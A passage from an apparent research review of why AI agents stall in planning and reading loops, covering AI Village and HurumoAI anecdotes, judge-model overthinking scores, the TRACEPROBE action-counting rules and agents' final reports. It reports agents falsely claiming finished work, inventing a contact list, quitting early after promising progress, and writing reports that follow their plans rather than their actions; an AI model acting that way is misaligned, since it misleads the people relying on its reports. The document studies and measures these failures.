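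Reminders seem to have had only a temporary effect. Kozobarich describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept promising progress and then quit 80 minutes early, until repeated nudges brought it back to work. Claude Fable 5.1 studied the Village's own logs for its paper and found that 1,574 automated nudges had produced no lasting change. Both findings can be true, since a nudge could get an agent working again for an afternoon without changing its habits. Fable also found that one edit to the agents' standing instructions raised the use of comments marked with "#" from 0% to 78% in three days. That was a small formatting change, and it doesn't show that a similar edit would get an agent to drop a metrics routine like the one Fable itself spent the next five weeks on.

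### A company staffed by agents

The journalist Evan Ratliff set up a start-up, HurumoAI, to find out what agents can and can't do. Apart from Ratliff, every co-founder and employee was an AI agent, as he told Scientific American. In the best-known episode, the agents took up a joke about a company offsite and exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours, using up $30 in credits, according to *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). The agents also falsely claimed to have done work, and these claims stayed in their memory.

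An interview with Ratliff on the podcast Clearer Thinking covers why autonomous agents need triggers and stop conditions. The offsite illustrates both. If every message in a shared channel prompts the other agents to reply, each reply triggers the next, and nothing in the conversation will end it. The fault is at least as much in how someone connected the agents as in the models.

HurumoAI is useful mainly because somebody else built it, with different software and for a different purpose, and its agents still began planning an event nobody had asked for. But it is only one company, and the journalist who created it was documenting it for a podcast. Two hours of runaway planning make a better story than routine work, so this incident can't show how often such planning happens.

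### Reasons the models may not be to blame

The Village's organizers call its events existence proofs, meaning that they show a behaviour can occur but not how often it occurs or what causes it.

Each model has only one running copy, with one memory. GPT-5's focus on proofs and receipts lasted from August 2025 to November 2026, through many different goals. This could equally be a trait of the model or the effect of a memory file that recorded certain routines early on and was reloaded every day. On 20 November 2026, GPT-5's five most recent computer sessions, started over about 40 minutes, all had the same title, which referred to a login procedure described in its memory file. The organizers suspect a similar effect in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which logged interface errors in its memory and then treated its next misclick as another system fault. Running a few fresh copies of each model on the same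 goal, with empty memories, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The agents also influence one another. When o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, the others accepted it, and the group lost more than eight hours. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, joined in the last days of the 2026 fundraiser and quickly adopted the others' habits of flooding message boards and waiting. But in a few trials, a single agent working on one of the Village's goals was typically about as effective as the whole group. Agents can therefore pick up habits from one another, but working in a group probably isn't the main reason they achieved so little.

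Awkward interfaces explain more of the agents' document writing in 2025 than in 2026. The agents first worked by moving a mouse and clicking on screenshots, which the early models did badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product for sale because it kept missing the buttons. An agent that could type easily but couldn't click "publish" had an obvious reason to write documents. According to Fable's study, the agents have since moved largely from clicking to typing commands, which suits language models far better. They kept writing metric snapshots and status updates after that change, so trouble with the mouse can't explain the later ones.

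The open-ended goals are harder to rule out as a cause. GPT-5.4 spent months trying to place its art, and its successes came when someone wanted a specific thing. For example, a commenter named Laura said she would rather have bold, witchy symbols than calm art. The agent made her a set of three for her kitchen, and she printed it and put it up.

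## Scoring transcripts with a judge model

Researchers need thousands of trajectories to measure how often agents get stuck as they did in the AI Village and whether this makes them fail. Most teams can't pay people to read that many, so they usually use a judge model, a language model that labels or scores each trajectory using a written rubric. The best-known measure of this kind is the overthinking score, which Cuadron and colleagues published in February 2025.

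### The overthinking score

Cuadron and colleagues ran agents on SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, and gave each full trajectory to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They didn't tell the judge whether the run had resolved its issue. They also kept the word "overthinking" out of the rubric, so that the judge wouldn't fall back on its own definition. The rubric asks whether the agent prefers its internal reasoning to interacting with its environment, and describes three behaviours:

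| Behaviour | What the judge looks for | What it might look like in the auth.ts job |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis paralysis | Heavy planning in place of interaction | The agent keeps revising its plan for the expiry check and never edits the file |
| Rogue actions | Several actions at once after a setback, without waiting for results | An edit fails, and the agent sends three more that assume it worked |
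| Premature disengagement | Ending the task without checking, out of overconfidence or because it looks impossible | The agent announces that the tests will pass and finishes without running them |

The judge combines all three into one score. A score of 0 to 3 means the agent always interacts with its environment, 4 to 7 means it sometimes relies too much on its own reasoning, and 8 to 10 means it relies completely on its own reasoning.

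In one of the rubric's worked examples, an agent that applies the same failed fix three times scores 0, with the explanation "Stuck in a loop is good", because it waits for a result each time. The rubric also treats summarizing the work so far as good, "even if done multiple times", so the score can't detect summarizing loops. An agent that rereads the same files or keeps updating PROGRESS.md would probably score low too, since each of those tool calls returns a result. The score mainly detects planning that stays in the model's text.

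To check the judge, four experts scored 20 randomly chosen trajectories by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with the judge's. Twenty trajectories is a small sample for three behaviours and eleven possible scores. The correlation can also be high even if the judge consistently scores, for example, two points above the experts.

### Scores and resolve rates

The paper reports 4,018 trajectories from 19 models in one place and 3,908 trajectories in another, and its list of models has 17 entries. It tested OpenAI's o1 in several configurations, which may explain the extra two models. The main result is two regression lines that predict a model's resolve rate from its average overthinking score. Among reasoning models, each additional point is associated with a resolve rate about 7.9 percentage points lower. Among other models, the difference is 15.9 points. The lines account for 89.2%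 and 83.9% of the variation in resolve rates, respectively.

Such a close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because each data point is a model and not a run. The reported p-value for the non-reasoning models, 0.010, makes it possible to work out how many points there were. For a line through $n$ points,

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{R^2(n-2)}{1-R^2}}$$

and an $R^2$ of 0.839 gives a p-value of 0.010 when $n = 6$. With so few models, general ability could easily produce the line. Cuadron and colleagues found that smaller models had higher scores, and smaller models also tend to be worse at fixing bugs, whether or not they plan too much.

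Reasoning models scored 3.5 on average and the others 2.2, a ratio of about 1.6, although the text of the paper says "nearly three times". The most closely matched models show no such gap. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, scored about the same as V3. QwQ-32B, also a reasoning model, averaged 2.28, while Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size from the same company, averaged 2.31. These comparisons make it doubtful that learning to reason raised the scores.

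Thinking longer didn't raise them either. At low reasoning effort, a setting that makes the model think less, o1 averaged 2.77, compared with 2.43 at high effort. (The paper describes the low-effort score as 35% higher, but these averages differ by 14%.)

The largest change came from native function calling, in which a model outputs tool calls in a structured format it learned in training instead of a text format explained in the prompt. With it, o1's resolve rate at high effort rose from 29.1% to 47.7%, and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. On a separate test of multi-turn tool use, the same switch raised o1's performance only from 36% to 41%, so Cuadron and colleagues doubt that function calling explains the whole improvement. Part of the fall in the overthinking score may come from the format, because a model that writes its actions as ordinary text can easily put several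 in one message, which the rubric counts as a rogue action.

### Does overthinking cause the failures?

Only analysis paralysis is a planning loop, and a single score doesn't show which of the three behaviours a run contained. Some kinds of premature disengagement also guarantee failure. In one of the rubric's examples, the agent announces a fix and finishes without applying it. Such a run gets a 10 and can't pass the tests, so part of the link between high scores and failure comes from how the rubric defines a high score. Scoring each behaviour separately would have shown how strongly analysis paralysis alone is linked to failure.

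Task difficulty could also explain the link, since an agent may plan more because a bug is hard and fail for the same reason. In a similar case outside agent runs, Claude Opus 4.6 translated a logic textbook into a formal language for *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), and its failed attempts typically used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as its successful ones. Hard items could produce this pattern by taking longer and failing more often, even if the extra reasoning does no harm. Comparing runs on the same task removes this problem.

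One of Cuadron and colleagues' own experiments makes that comparison. They ran o1 several times at low effort on each issue and kept the run with the lowest overthinking score:

| Method | Cost of the runs | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| One run at high effort | $1,400 | 29.1% |
| One run at low effort | $400 | 21.0% |
| Lower-scored of two runs at low effort | $800 | 27.3% |
| Lowest-scored of three runs at low effort | $1,200 | 30.3% |

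Selecting from two runs nearly matched high effort at 43% less cost, though these figures exclude the cost of running the judge on every trajectory. The three-run method's 1.2-point lead over high effort is too small to mean much, since the margin of error on each rate would be about four points even with all 500 issues.

The gain over a single low-effort run is more informative. Let $b$ be the share of issues that both runs resolve, $d$ the share that exactly one resolves, and $q$ how often the successful run has the lower score when only one succeeds. Choosing at random would resolve $b + d/2 = 21.0\%$ of the issues, and choosing by score resolved $b + qd = 27.3\%$. Subtracting gives

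$$\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)d = 6.3\%$$

Since $b$ can't be negative, $d$ is at most 42%, so $q$ is at least 0.65. When only one of the two runs worked, the score picked it out at least 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Both runs had the same model and the same issue, so differences in model ability or issue difficulty can't explain this.

The experiment only chose between finished runs, so it still doesn't show that reducing overthinking would help. If one run edits auth.ts and passes the tests, while another claims success without editing anything, the judge might score them 0 and 10. Choosing the first is right, but no agent has been made to plan less. The judge could also see signs of the outcome, such as error messages and the agent's own test results, and may have given lower scores to runs that looked less broken. A good control would be to ask the same judge which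 run probably fixed the issue, without mentioning planning. If that works equally well, the overthinking score adds nothing to the selection.

A stronger test would change how much the agent thinks. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*. They calculated "overthinking rates" for DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on nine kinds of agent task, using a metric that Xingyu Chen and colleagues had developed in 2024 for models that spend too much effort on simple problems. R1 tended to overthink more, especially on a simulated shopping website, where its rate was highest, even though Claude wrote longer reasoning on seven of the nine kinds of task. In another experiment, the models had to act without first writing a thought. R1's accuracy on the shopping site fell from 78% to 71%, while Claude's rose from 76% to 89%. With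 55 shopping tasks, these are differences of only four and seven tasks, and this didn't stop the models from reasoning internally. Still, the results don't support the idea that the model with the higher overthinking rate gains more from thinking less.

### Evidence from newer models

The models in Cuadron and colleagues' study date from 2024 and early 2025, and no one seems to have directly repeated it on the agents of 2026. Some later studies use "overthinking" to mean something else. Ren, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ADORA*, apply the overthinking score to answers to mathematics problems, where there is no environment to interact with. *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (2025) rewrites the prompt to ask about concrete mathematical steps instead. In *DyCon* (2026), overthinking means reasoning that continues after the correct answer has first appeared. None of these results can show whether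 newer agents plan instead of acting.

The closest recent evidence comes from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, in which Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed essential information from coding and database tasks so that an agent could succeed only by asking a simulated person for it. A judge model then sorted more than 3,600 failed runs into categories. In one category, agents never make the critical tool call, most often because they use up their steps in what the paper calls "analysis loops". This category is much closer to a planning loop than the overthinking score is.

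On the database tasks, when agents could not ask a person, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted the critical call in 33 of its 40 tool-use failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro omitted it in 28 of 50. GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro omitted it only once each, in 19 and 14 failures respectively. When these two models failed, they usually made the call with wrong details. When agents could ask a person, Gemini omitted the call in only 3 of 17 failures, but Opus still omitted it in 21 of 30.

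At least some models from early 2026 still explored at length without acting, but this doesn't establish how often they do so in ordinary work. The agents had no way to ask questions and couldn't succeed without one, and holding back a query may have been more sensible than running one based on a guess. Tool-use failures were also a smaller problem for Opus than failures of logic, of which it had 97 under the same conditions.

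Results from *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) help test the broader idea that agents fail because they reason too much. Agents were given 600 computer tasks in which other agents' reports conflicted with the facts. Models that spent a larger share of their tokens on reasoning tended to do worse (rank correlation about −0.70). But when Lai and colleagues raised the effort setting of individual models from low to high, only one of the ten became clearly worse, and Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 13.8% to 20.8%. The model that became worse, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0% and ran out of steps on 89% of tasks at high effort. Lai and colleagues blame loops of internal thinking, but they also describe repetitive tool calls, so planning may not be the whole problem.

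Comparing models can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about what happens when one model thinks more, which is a good reason to distrust the 2025 regression lines as causal evidence.

Too little reasoning can also leave a task undone. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents had four hours to improve a procedure for training AI models, and 12 of the 19 zero scores came from the two lowest effort settings. Some of the 19 agents that scored zero had quit early and left an empty workspace. Early exits might also partly explain why o1 had a slightly higher overthinking score at low effort. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) finds that the Claude 5.5 models do much better on research tasks when they reason more, though some other models don't.

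Reasoning can still stop an agent from acting. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) compares the same coordinating model with thinking on and off. In one example, the thinking version concluded that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching for it. The examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

Judges can also label what an agent does at each step instead of giving the whole transcript one score. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, had Claude Sonnet 5 do this for runs at different effort settings. Agents checked their work more at higher effort. On command-line tasks that an agent built on Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest settings, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. The agent didn't need the extra checks to pass these tasks,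 but the comparison excludes tasks where the outcome changed, so it can't show that checking is useless elsewhere.

### Building a judge for planning loops

Each rubric question should cover one behaviour. For planning loops, the judge can read a stretch of the trajectory and answer the three questions about task state, learning and later use separately. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) has a judge answer a similarly narrow yes-or-no question about whether the agent's actions fully carried out its plan. The rubric in *SWEET* (2026), written for comparing two reasoning traces, includes a warning that long reasoning, a wrong answer or an unfinished task doesn't by itself prove overthinking. It also lets the judge answer "unclear" when asked whether a difference is meaningful.

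A few broad labels usually work better than many narrow ones. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), a judge model sorting agents' plans matched rule-based labels 43% of the time with ten categories and 64% with broader ones.

The next step is to remove anything that reveals the outcome, such as the benchmark's verdict, and preferably the model's name and effort setting too. The judge in *CocoaBench* (2026) receives the expected answer and the evaluator's feedback. That is sensible for explaining known failures, but it would bias a test of whether loops are associated with failure, because the judge could report a loop in any run it was told had failed.

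Blinding can make a judge less reliable. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, the best judge agreed with people on 92% of samples when it had reference answers and 81% when it didn't. That judge had to decide whether a plan was correct, which is hard without an answer key. It is easier to tell from the trajectory alone whether an agent used its plan. But the judge still needs the user's request and the actual changes to files, not only the agent's account of them. Fei and colleagues gave their judge access to code and logs for this reason.

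The next step is to have people label a sample that includes passed and failed runs from every model under comparison. *Skill Coverage* (2026) sets out a sensible order: two people label the sample independently, the judge labels the same sample, and the researchers check the agreement before they finalize the prompt and run it on everything else. The definitions will probably need revising, since Fei and colleagues' three experts took five rounds of labelling to agree well on 50 trajectories. A revised rubric should be tested on fresh trajectories because it may fit the old sample too closely. If the judge still isn't good enough, it can propose labels for people to check. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 proposed labels with evidence, and two people read each full trajectory and made the final decision.

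Finally, measure agreement in a way that allows for chance. If 10 of 100 stretches are loops, a judge that never reports a loop agrees with people 90% of the time and is worthless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. For the judge that never reports a loop, both are 0.90, so kappa is 0. If the judge instead flags ten stretches and seven of them are loops, $p_o$ is 0.94, $p_e$ is 0.82 and kappa is about 0.67. Plain kappa counts every mismatch equally, so it suits yes-or-no labels better than scores from 0 to 10, where confusing a 7 with an 8 matters little.

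Agreement between human annotators is a realistic target for a judge model. In *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), human annotators reached a kappa of 0.70 with one another and 0.62 with the judge, so much of the judge's disagreement probably reflected unclear cases. Agreement can be higher when the labels are simpler. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, judges classified the purpose of agents' actions, and their agreement with three human annotators averaged 0.93 over more than 15,000 labels. Trinh and colleagues report 0.928 for agreement between repeated runs of the same judge. Consistency between runs can't replace a comparison with human annotators, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

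## Detecting the pattern by counting actions

A program that can tell reads, edits and test runs apart can count them and flag any transcript in which, for example, the agent reads for a long time without editing. A fixed rule like this avoids two drawbacks of judge models, which cost money on every run and can produce different verdicts on the same transcript. The earlier figures on long stretches of reading come from such a program, TRACEPROBE, which Shu and colleagues published in July 2026.

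### How TRACEPROBE labels actions

Scaffolds record their runs in different formats, so TRACEPROBE first converts each log into a common sequence of actions. Every action gets one of nine types: reading a file, writing a file, searching, running a command, updating a plan, navigating, fetching, starting a sub-agent, or reasoning. TRACEPROBE also notes the action's target, such as a file path or a search query, and adds a label for its effect:

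| Effect label | When an action gets it |
|---|---|
| Survived | A write is still in place at the end of the run |
| Reverted | A later write to the same file overwrites it |
| Failed | The action doesn't succeed |
| Justified | The agent reads or searches a relevant file, or runs a validation command such as a test |
| Off-anchor | The agent successfully reads or searches something outside the relevant files |
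| Recorded | A plan update, navigation, fetch or sub-agent start succeeds |
| Reasoning | The step contains only the model's reasoning |

On a benchmark, the relevant files are those that the reference fix changes. This labelling doesn't use a language model, so the same log always gets the same labels.

The labels describe what happened but give little information about whether it helped. A PROGRESS.md that nobody opens again and a correct fix to auth.ts are both labeled "survived". Reading a file is labeled "off-anchor" even when it rules out a wrong explanation.

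The "recorded" label gives a rough upper limit on how often agents called planning tools. In the five settings that Shu and colleagues tested, recorded actions averaged between 2.2% and 9.5% of a run's actions, excluding reasoning. Even if all of them were plan updates, planning-tool calls made up less than a tenth of those actions on average. That figure doesn't include plans that the model wrote as ordinary text.

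### The rules, and what they miss

Four of TRACEPROBE's rules bear on planning and reading:

| Rule | What triggers it | Resolved runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | At least 10 consecutive searches or file reads, with no file write and no validation command between them | 41.1% | 56.1% |
| Re-read churn | At least 3 reads of the same file within 10 actions, with no write to that file in between | 34.0% | 44.7% |
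| Redundant search | The same search query at least twice within 10 actions | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| Structured plan absence | At least 5 file writes with no earlier call to a planning or to-do tool | 9.1% | 13.3% |

In the made-up run where the agent kept reading, it made six searches and reads in a row and opened auth.ts twice. None of the four rules would flag it yet. If the agent made another new search and then went back to the same two files, re-read churn would appear at step 11, when it opened auth.ts for the third time. A search loop would appear at step 13 if the agent followed those two reads with another.

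The stricter rule in *DeLoop* counts only repeated calls that return the same result. In one of its examples, an agent counting clusters of servers searches three times for an unvisited server without marking the one it found, and gets the same coordinates each time. This rule would flag the made-up run at step 8, when auth.ts comes back unchanged. It would never flag an agent that reads a hundred different files or keeps slightly rewording its plan, because each call would count as new.

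TRACEPROBE is worse at detecting the other forms of the loop. None of its rules counts repeated plan updates. An agent that writes reports instead of the fix resets the search-loop count with each report, because creating a report is a file write. If the agent writes five reports without calling a planning tool, TRACEPROBE will flag the run for having no plan.

Any rule of this kind also depends on recognizing edits. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) classified the actions in 143,209 runs. In a general-purpose scaffold, GPT-5.5 made only 0.5% of its edits with the editing tool and 69.0% by running Python scripts. A rule that counted only uses of the editing tool would make this agent appear to read endlessly and almost never edit. Their classification program matched the consensus of six language models on the main purpose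 of 82.4% of sampled actions, so even careful rules will probably miscount some actions.

### What a flag says about one run

Shu and colleagues ran all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks once in each of five settings: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and the open-source scaffold OpenCode with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. Of the 2,500 runs, 685 (27.4%) failed.

Search loops occurred in 56.1% of the failed runs. This is easy to misread as a 56% chance that a run with a search loop will fail. A reviewer needs the opposite figure, the share of flagged runs that fail, and that also depends on how common failure is:

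$$P(\text{fail}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.561\times 0.274}{0.561\times 0.274+0.411\times 0.726}\approx 0.34$$

The same calculation in approximate numbers of runs looks like this:

| | Failed | Resolved | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | 384 | 746 | 34% |
| No search loop | 301 | 1,069 | 22% |
| All runs | 685 | 1,815 | 27% |

A search loop therefore raises the chance of failure from 27% to 34%. Stopping every run at its first search loop would have ended 746 runs that went on to succeed and 384 that went on to fail, so the flag is better used to choose which trajectories to read than to stop runs.

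Some recent systems treat flags this way. *CANDID* (2026), designed for agents that operate a computer, has a rule that deliberately flags too much. A language model must confirm that the run is stagnant before the system intervenes. *TokenEconomizer* also calls its monitoring model only after a rule has fired. The model gets a digest with some counters and the last 24 actions, but not the task or the contents of any file. It is instructed to leave the agent alone if there is any sign of progress.

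*SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares possible next actions when a rule flags a pattern. One rule detects when an agent keeps reading after an edit without running a test. The agent then proposes several next actions, and the system briefly runs two of them from the same point, for example more reading and a test run. The agent continues with whichever makes clearer progress. This comparison gives direct evidence on whether the reading was worth continuing, which a count can't provide.

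### Hard tasks produce more flags

Task difficulty explains part of the link between search loops and failure. SWE-bench Verified includes human estimates of how long each fix should take. Search loops occurred in 34.2% of runs on tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, 49.5% on those estimated at 15 minutes to an hour, and 67.6% on longer ones. The failure rate also rose across these groups, from 15% to 31% to 60%.

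If failed and resolved runs had search loops equally often within each of these three groups, failed runs would still have them more often overall, because more of the failures come from hard tasks. With the study's numbers, 49.8% of failed runs and 43.5% of resolved runs would have a search loop. That gap of 6.3 points is about two fifths of the actual gap of 15 points. Three broad groups can't capture all the differences in difficulty, so difficulty probably explains more of the gap than this.

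Shu and colleagues also applied the same rules and thresholds to 1,330 runs on the Python tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, which are harder. Their measure of how strongly each rule is associated with failure works out to be an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio above 1 means the pattern is more common in successful runs. On SWE-bench Verified, search loops appeared in 41.1% of resolved runs and 56.1% of failed runs, so the ratio is (0.411/0.589) / (0.561/0.439), or 0.55.

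| Rule | Odds ratio, Verified | Odds ratio, Pro | Runs flagged, Verified | Runs flagged, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | 0.55 | 0.64 | 45.2% | 65.0% |
| Re-read churn | 0.64 | 0.84 | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| Structured plan absence | 0.65 | 0.84 | 10.2% | 30.0% |
| Redundant search | 0.83 | 1.19 | 10.1% | 13.5% |

The search loop held up best, but it flagged about two thirds of the runs on SWE-Bench Pro, so it would barely narrow down which ones to read.

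The meaning of a count can also change with the agent. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 64,380 runs by 126 combinations of model and scaffold. In 61 combinations, searching and reading tended to make up a smaller share of actions in successful runs than in failed ones, and in 44 they tended to make up a larger share. More testing was associated with success in 55 combinations and with failure in 29. A threshold tuned on one agent could therefore favour the worse runs of another.

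Exact repetition was more consistently linked to failure. Successful runs repeated fewer commands word for word than unsuccessful ones in 86 combinations and more in 15, although the average effect was small. When monitoring several agents, repeated identical actions are probably a better warning sign than reading.

### Long runs and failure

The simplest count is the number of steps. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) compared resolved and failed runs of three coding agents and found that the failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer. They suggested that stopping runs early could reduce wasted computation. Ma and colleagues almost always found the same pattern, with success associated with shorter runs in 111 combinations and with longer runs in only 4. But neither study limited its comparisons to runs of the same task.

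Tural Mehtiyev and Wesley Assunção did so in *Beyond Resolution Rates* (April 2026). They collected 9,374 runs by 19 agents, nearly all of which had attempted the same 500 tasks. This allowed two comparisons. They could fix the agent and compare its successes with its failures, or fix the task and compare the agents that resolved it with those that didn't. An invented example with two agents and three tasks shows how the answers can conflict:

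| Task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 steps, resolved | 10 steps, resolved |
| Medium | 40 steps, resolved | 30 steps, failed |
| Hard | 60 steps, failed | 50 steps, failed |

Each agent's failed runs are longer on average than its successful ones. Agent A averages 30 steps when it succeeds and 60 when it fails, and Agent B averages 10 and 40. Comparing the two agents on the same task gives the opposite result. Their outcomes differed only on the medium task, where Agent A succeeded in 40 steps and Agent B failed after 30. Agents take more steps on harder tasks and fail them more often, which is enough to make each agent's failures longer even though the agent that takes more steps does better.

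In the real data, failed runs were longer than successful runs for each of the 19 agents, by 14.0% to 111.9%. Comparing runs on the same task reversed the result. On the 416 tasks that some agents resolved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and successful runs were longer on 263 of those tasks.

Comparing different agents on one task can't show that extra steps cause success, because stronger models may tend to work longer, and Agent A may be one of them. But the comparison removes the main reason for assuming that a long run is stuck. In Shu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 resolved 78.4% of the tasks in Codex, with a median of 24 steps, and 64.2% in OpenCode, with a median of 14.

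Reasoning effort gives another way to compare long and short runs, this time with the model and scaffold both fixed. When Badertdinov and Golubev compared Claude Opus 4.8 at its low and very high effort settings, its runs grew from 31.3 to 54.4 actions. More than half of the additional actions were exploration and reading. They also measured an "unproductive tail", the number of actions after the agent's last successful write outside the test files or its last passing test. It became shorter by half an action, so the longer runs didn't end in more idle activity. (A progress log saved among the project's files would count as a write here, so the measure could miss a summarizing loop.)

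### Reading before editing

Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the order of actions was more informative than their number. Across the 19 agents, those that made their first edit later tended to resolve more tasks (rank correlation 0.68), as did those that spent more of the run on validation (0.50). Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing tended to resolve fewer (−0.78).

For example, two agents each took 32 steps on the same issue in the astropy project. One read the code first and had several tests fail before one passed. The other edited on its first step and then alternated between edits and errors until the run ended. A monitor that used early edits as a sign of progress would have rated the second agent higher.

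Still, each data point in these correlations is an agent, and the agents differ greatly in ability. Claude 3 Opus edited immediately and resolved 15.1% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model, didn't edit until about the ninth step and resolved 78% or 79%, depending on the scaffold. Agents kept nearly the same habits on small and large fixes, so we can't tell from the data what would happen if one of them read more. One agent, the Trae scaffold with a Doubao model, resolved 78% of the tasks with almost no validation.

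Adding or removing one visible part of an agent's validation may change its results very little. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compares runs with and without changed instructions about writing tests. The researchers told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file. They told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner to write none, which stopped them from writing tests on 68.0% and 74.6% of tasks, respectively. None of the four models had a statistically significant change in results, and Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, puts the largest difference at 2.6 percentage points. The experiment doesn't show that validation is useless, because the agents could still run a project's existing tests.

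### How far reading and planning can be blamed

If most failures happened because reading and planning kept agents from acting, many failed runs would end without an edit to a relevant file. TRACEPROBE records when an agent first reads a relevant file, when it first writes to one, and when it has written to all of them. Depending on the setting, agents read a relevant file in 97.8% to 99.8% of runs and wrote to one in 91.8% to 95.8%.

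By these percentages, 148 of the 2,500 runs across the five settings never wrote to a relevant file. Even if all 148 failed, the other 537 failures (78%) included such a write, so loops that prevented any relevant edit can account for at most 22% of the failures. The true share is probably lower, since some of those 148 agents must have edited the wrong file or fixed the bug somewhere else. This limit doesn't cover loops that start after the first relevant edit.

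(Another milestone, the first passing test, is much less believable. Fewer than 3% of runs reached it, although more than a third ran a recognized test command near the end. Either the tests seldom worked in that environment or TRACEPROBE failed to recognize passing ones.)

*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at agents that find the right code and still fail. It compared each run with the reference fix, function by function. On SWE-bench Verified, in two scaffolds, the five more capable of the seven models edited the right functions in 60% to 69% of their failed runs. The analysis excluded runs that ended before the agent produced usable output or edits. This could hide some planning loops, but it removed only 7 of GPT-5's 170 failures in the SWE-agent scaffold.

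They then sorted 914 failures of this kind. In about 40%, the agent reached the right code and later overwrote its own work or kept changing it without settling on a fix. In five runs, it produced a patch identical to the reference fix and then destroyed it. Kim and colleagues submitted those intermediate patches, and all five passed the tests. These agents needed to stop editing, so an instruction to plan less and act more could have made things worse.

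Agents in this study also opened 8 to 12 times as many files as the reference fix changed, although they may have needed some of those files to understand the code. The results depend on the benchmark. On PolyBench Verified, which covers four programming languages, the same five models edited the right functions in only 21% to 33% of their failures. Finding the code was a much bigger obstacle there, and more searching might have helped.

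Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that looked simple but that all 19 agents failed. They studied the best-performing agent's attempt at each task. The agent found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in 10. Its usual mistake was to repair a symptom rather than the cause. In one task, the plotting library matplotlib doubled an image's resolution setting each time it saved and reloaded a figure. The reference fix changed three lines in the code that saves the figure, but the agent edited four files that control the display.

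Repeated attempts can also fail in the same place. Li and colleagues collected five attempts at each of 300 issues. Where all five failed, the agents were acting, but mostly on the same files each time. On these issues, the sets of files changed in any two attempts had an average overlap of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1.

On bug-fixing benchmarks, too much reading or planning is at most a secondary cause of failure for capable models. This doesn't carry over to work such as the AI Village's, where agents had no hidden tests to pass and could keep producing reports for weeks.

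Too little planning is also associated with failure. Among Shu and colleagues' runs on SWE-bench Verified, about 36% of those flagged for structured plan absence failed, compared with 34% of those flagged for search loops. But the rule for plan absence only flags runs with at least five file writes, so it selects for harder tasks. Its results also depend heavily on the scaffold. On SWE-Bench Pro, it flagged 49.6% of Opus 4.6's runs in Claude Code and 0.4% in OpenCode, although the model resolved similar shares of the tasks in both. A missing call to a planning tool may therefore reflect the scaffold more than whether the agent had a plan.

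## Measuring progress separately from output volume

Most people who give an agent a task read its final message about what it did and how things turned out. Few read the trajectory or analyze it with a program. The same model wrote the message and the rest of the output, so the message can't establish whether the output achieved anything.

### What an agent's report leaves out

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' reports with logs of the agents' actions. They took 5,851 real sessions with 355,942 tool calls from the SWE-chat collection and treated the last message of each session as the report. A language model split the reports into claims, and fixed rules or the model matched each claim to at most one tool call. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the tool calls in its session.

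The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, but a report has to be shorter than the log. The comparison is also a little unfair to the agents, because a session can contain several requests and the last message may cover only the final request.

In a second test, a model saw only the report and had to list the kinds of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running commands. Its lists scored 0.20 on average against the real logs, where 1 would be a perfect match, so a reader recovers about a fifth of the log. This figure mostly reflects length again. If a reader lists $n$ actions, all correct, from a log of $N$, the score is

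$$F_1 = \frac{2n}{n+N}$$

which is 0.13 for four actions out of 59. The median score was 0.14.

More worryingly, reports left out about as much of the log when the work was poor as when it was good. The omitted share was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or deleted the agent's lines, so readers can't take a sparse report as a sign of poor work.

The further an agent's actions departed from its plan, the more the order of actions in its report resembled the plan rather than the log (rank correlation 0.55). Part of this correlation may come from how the measures are built, since both use the same plan and log, and it covers only the order of six broad kinds of action. But it suggests that an agent that planned a lot and then did something else may write a report as if it had carried out the plan.

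### Claims of finished work

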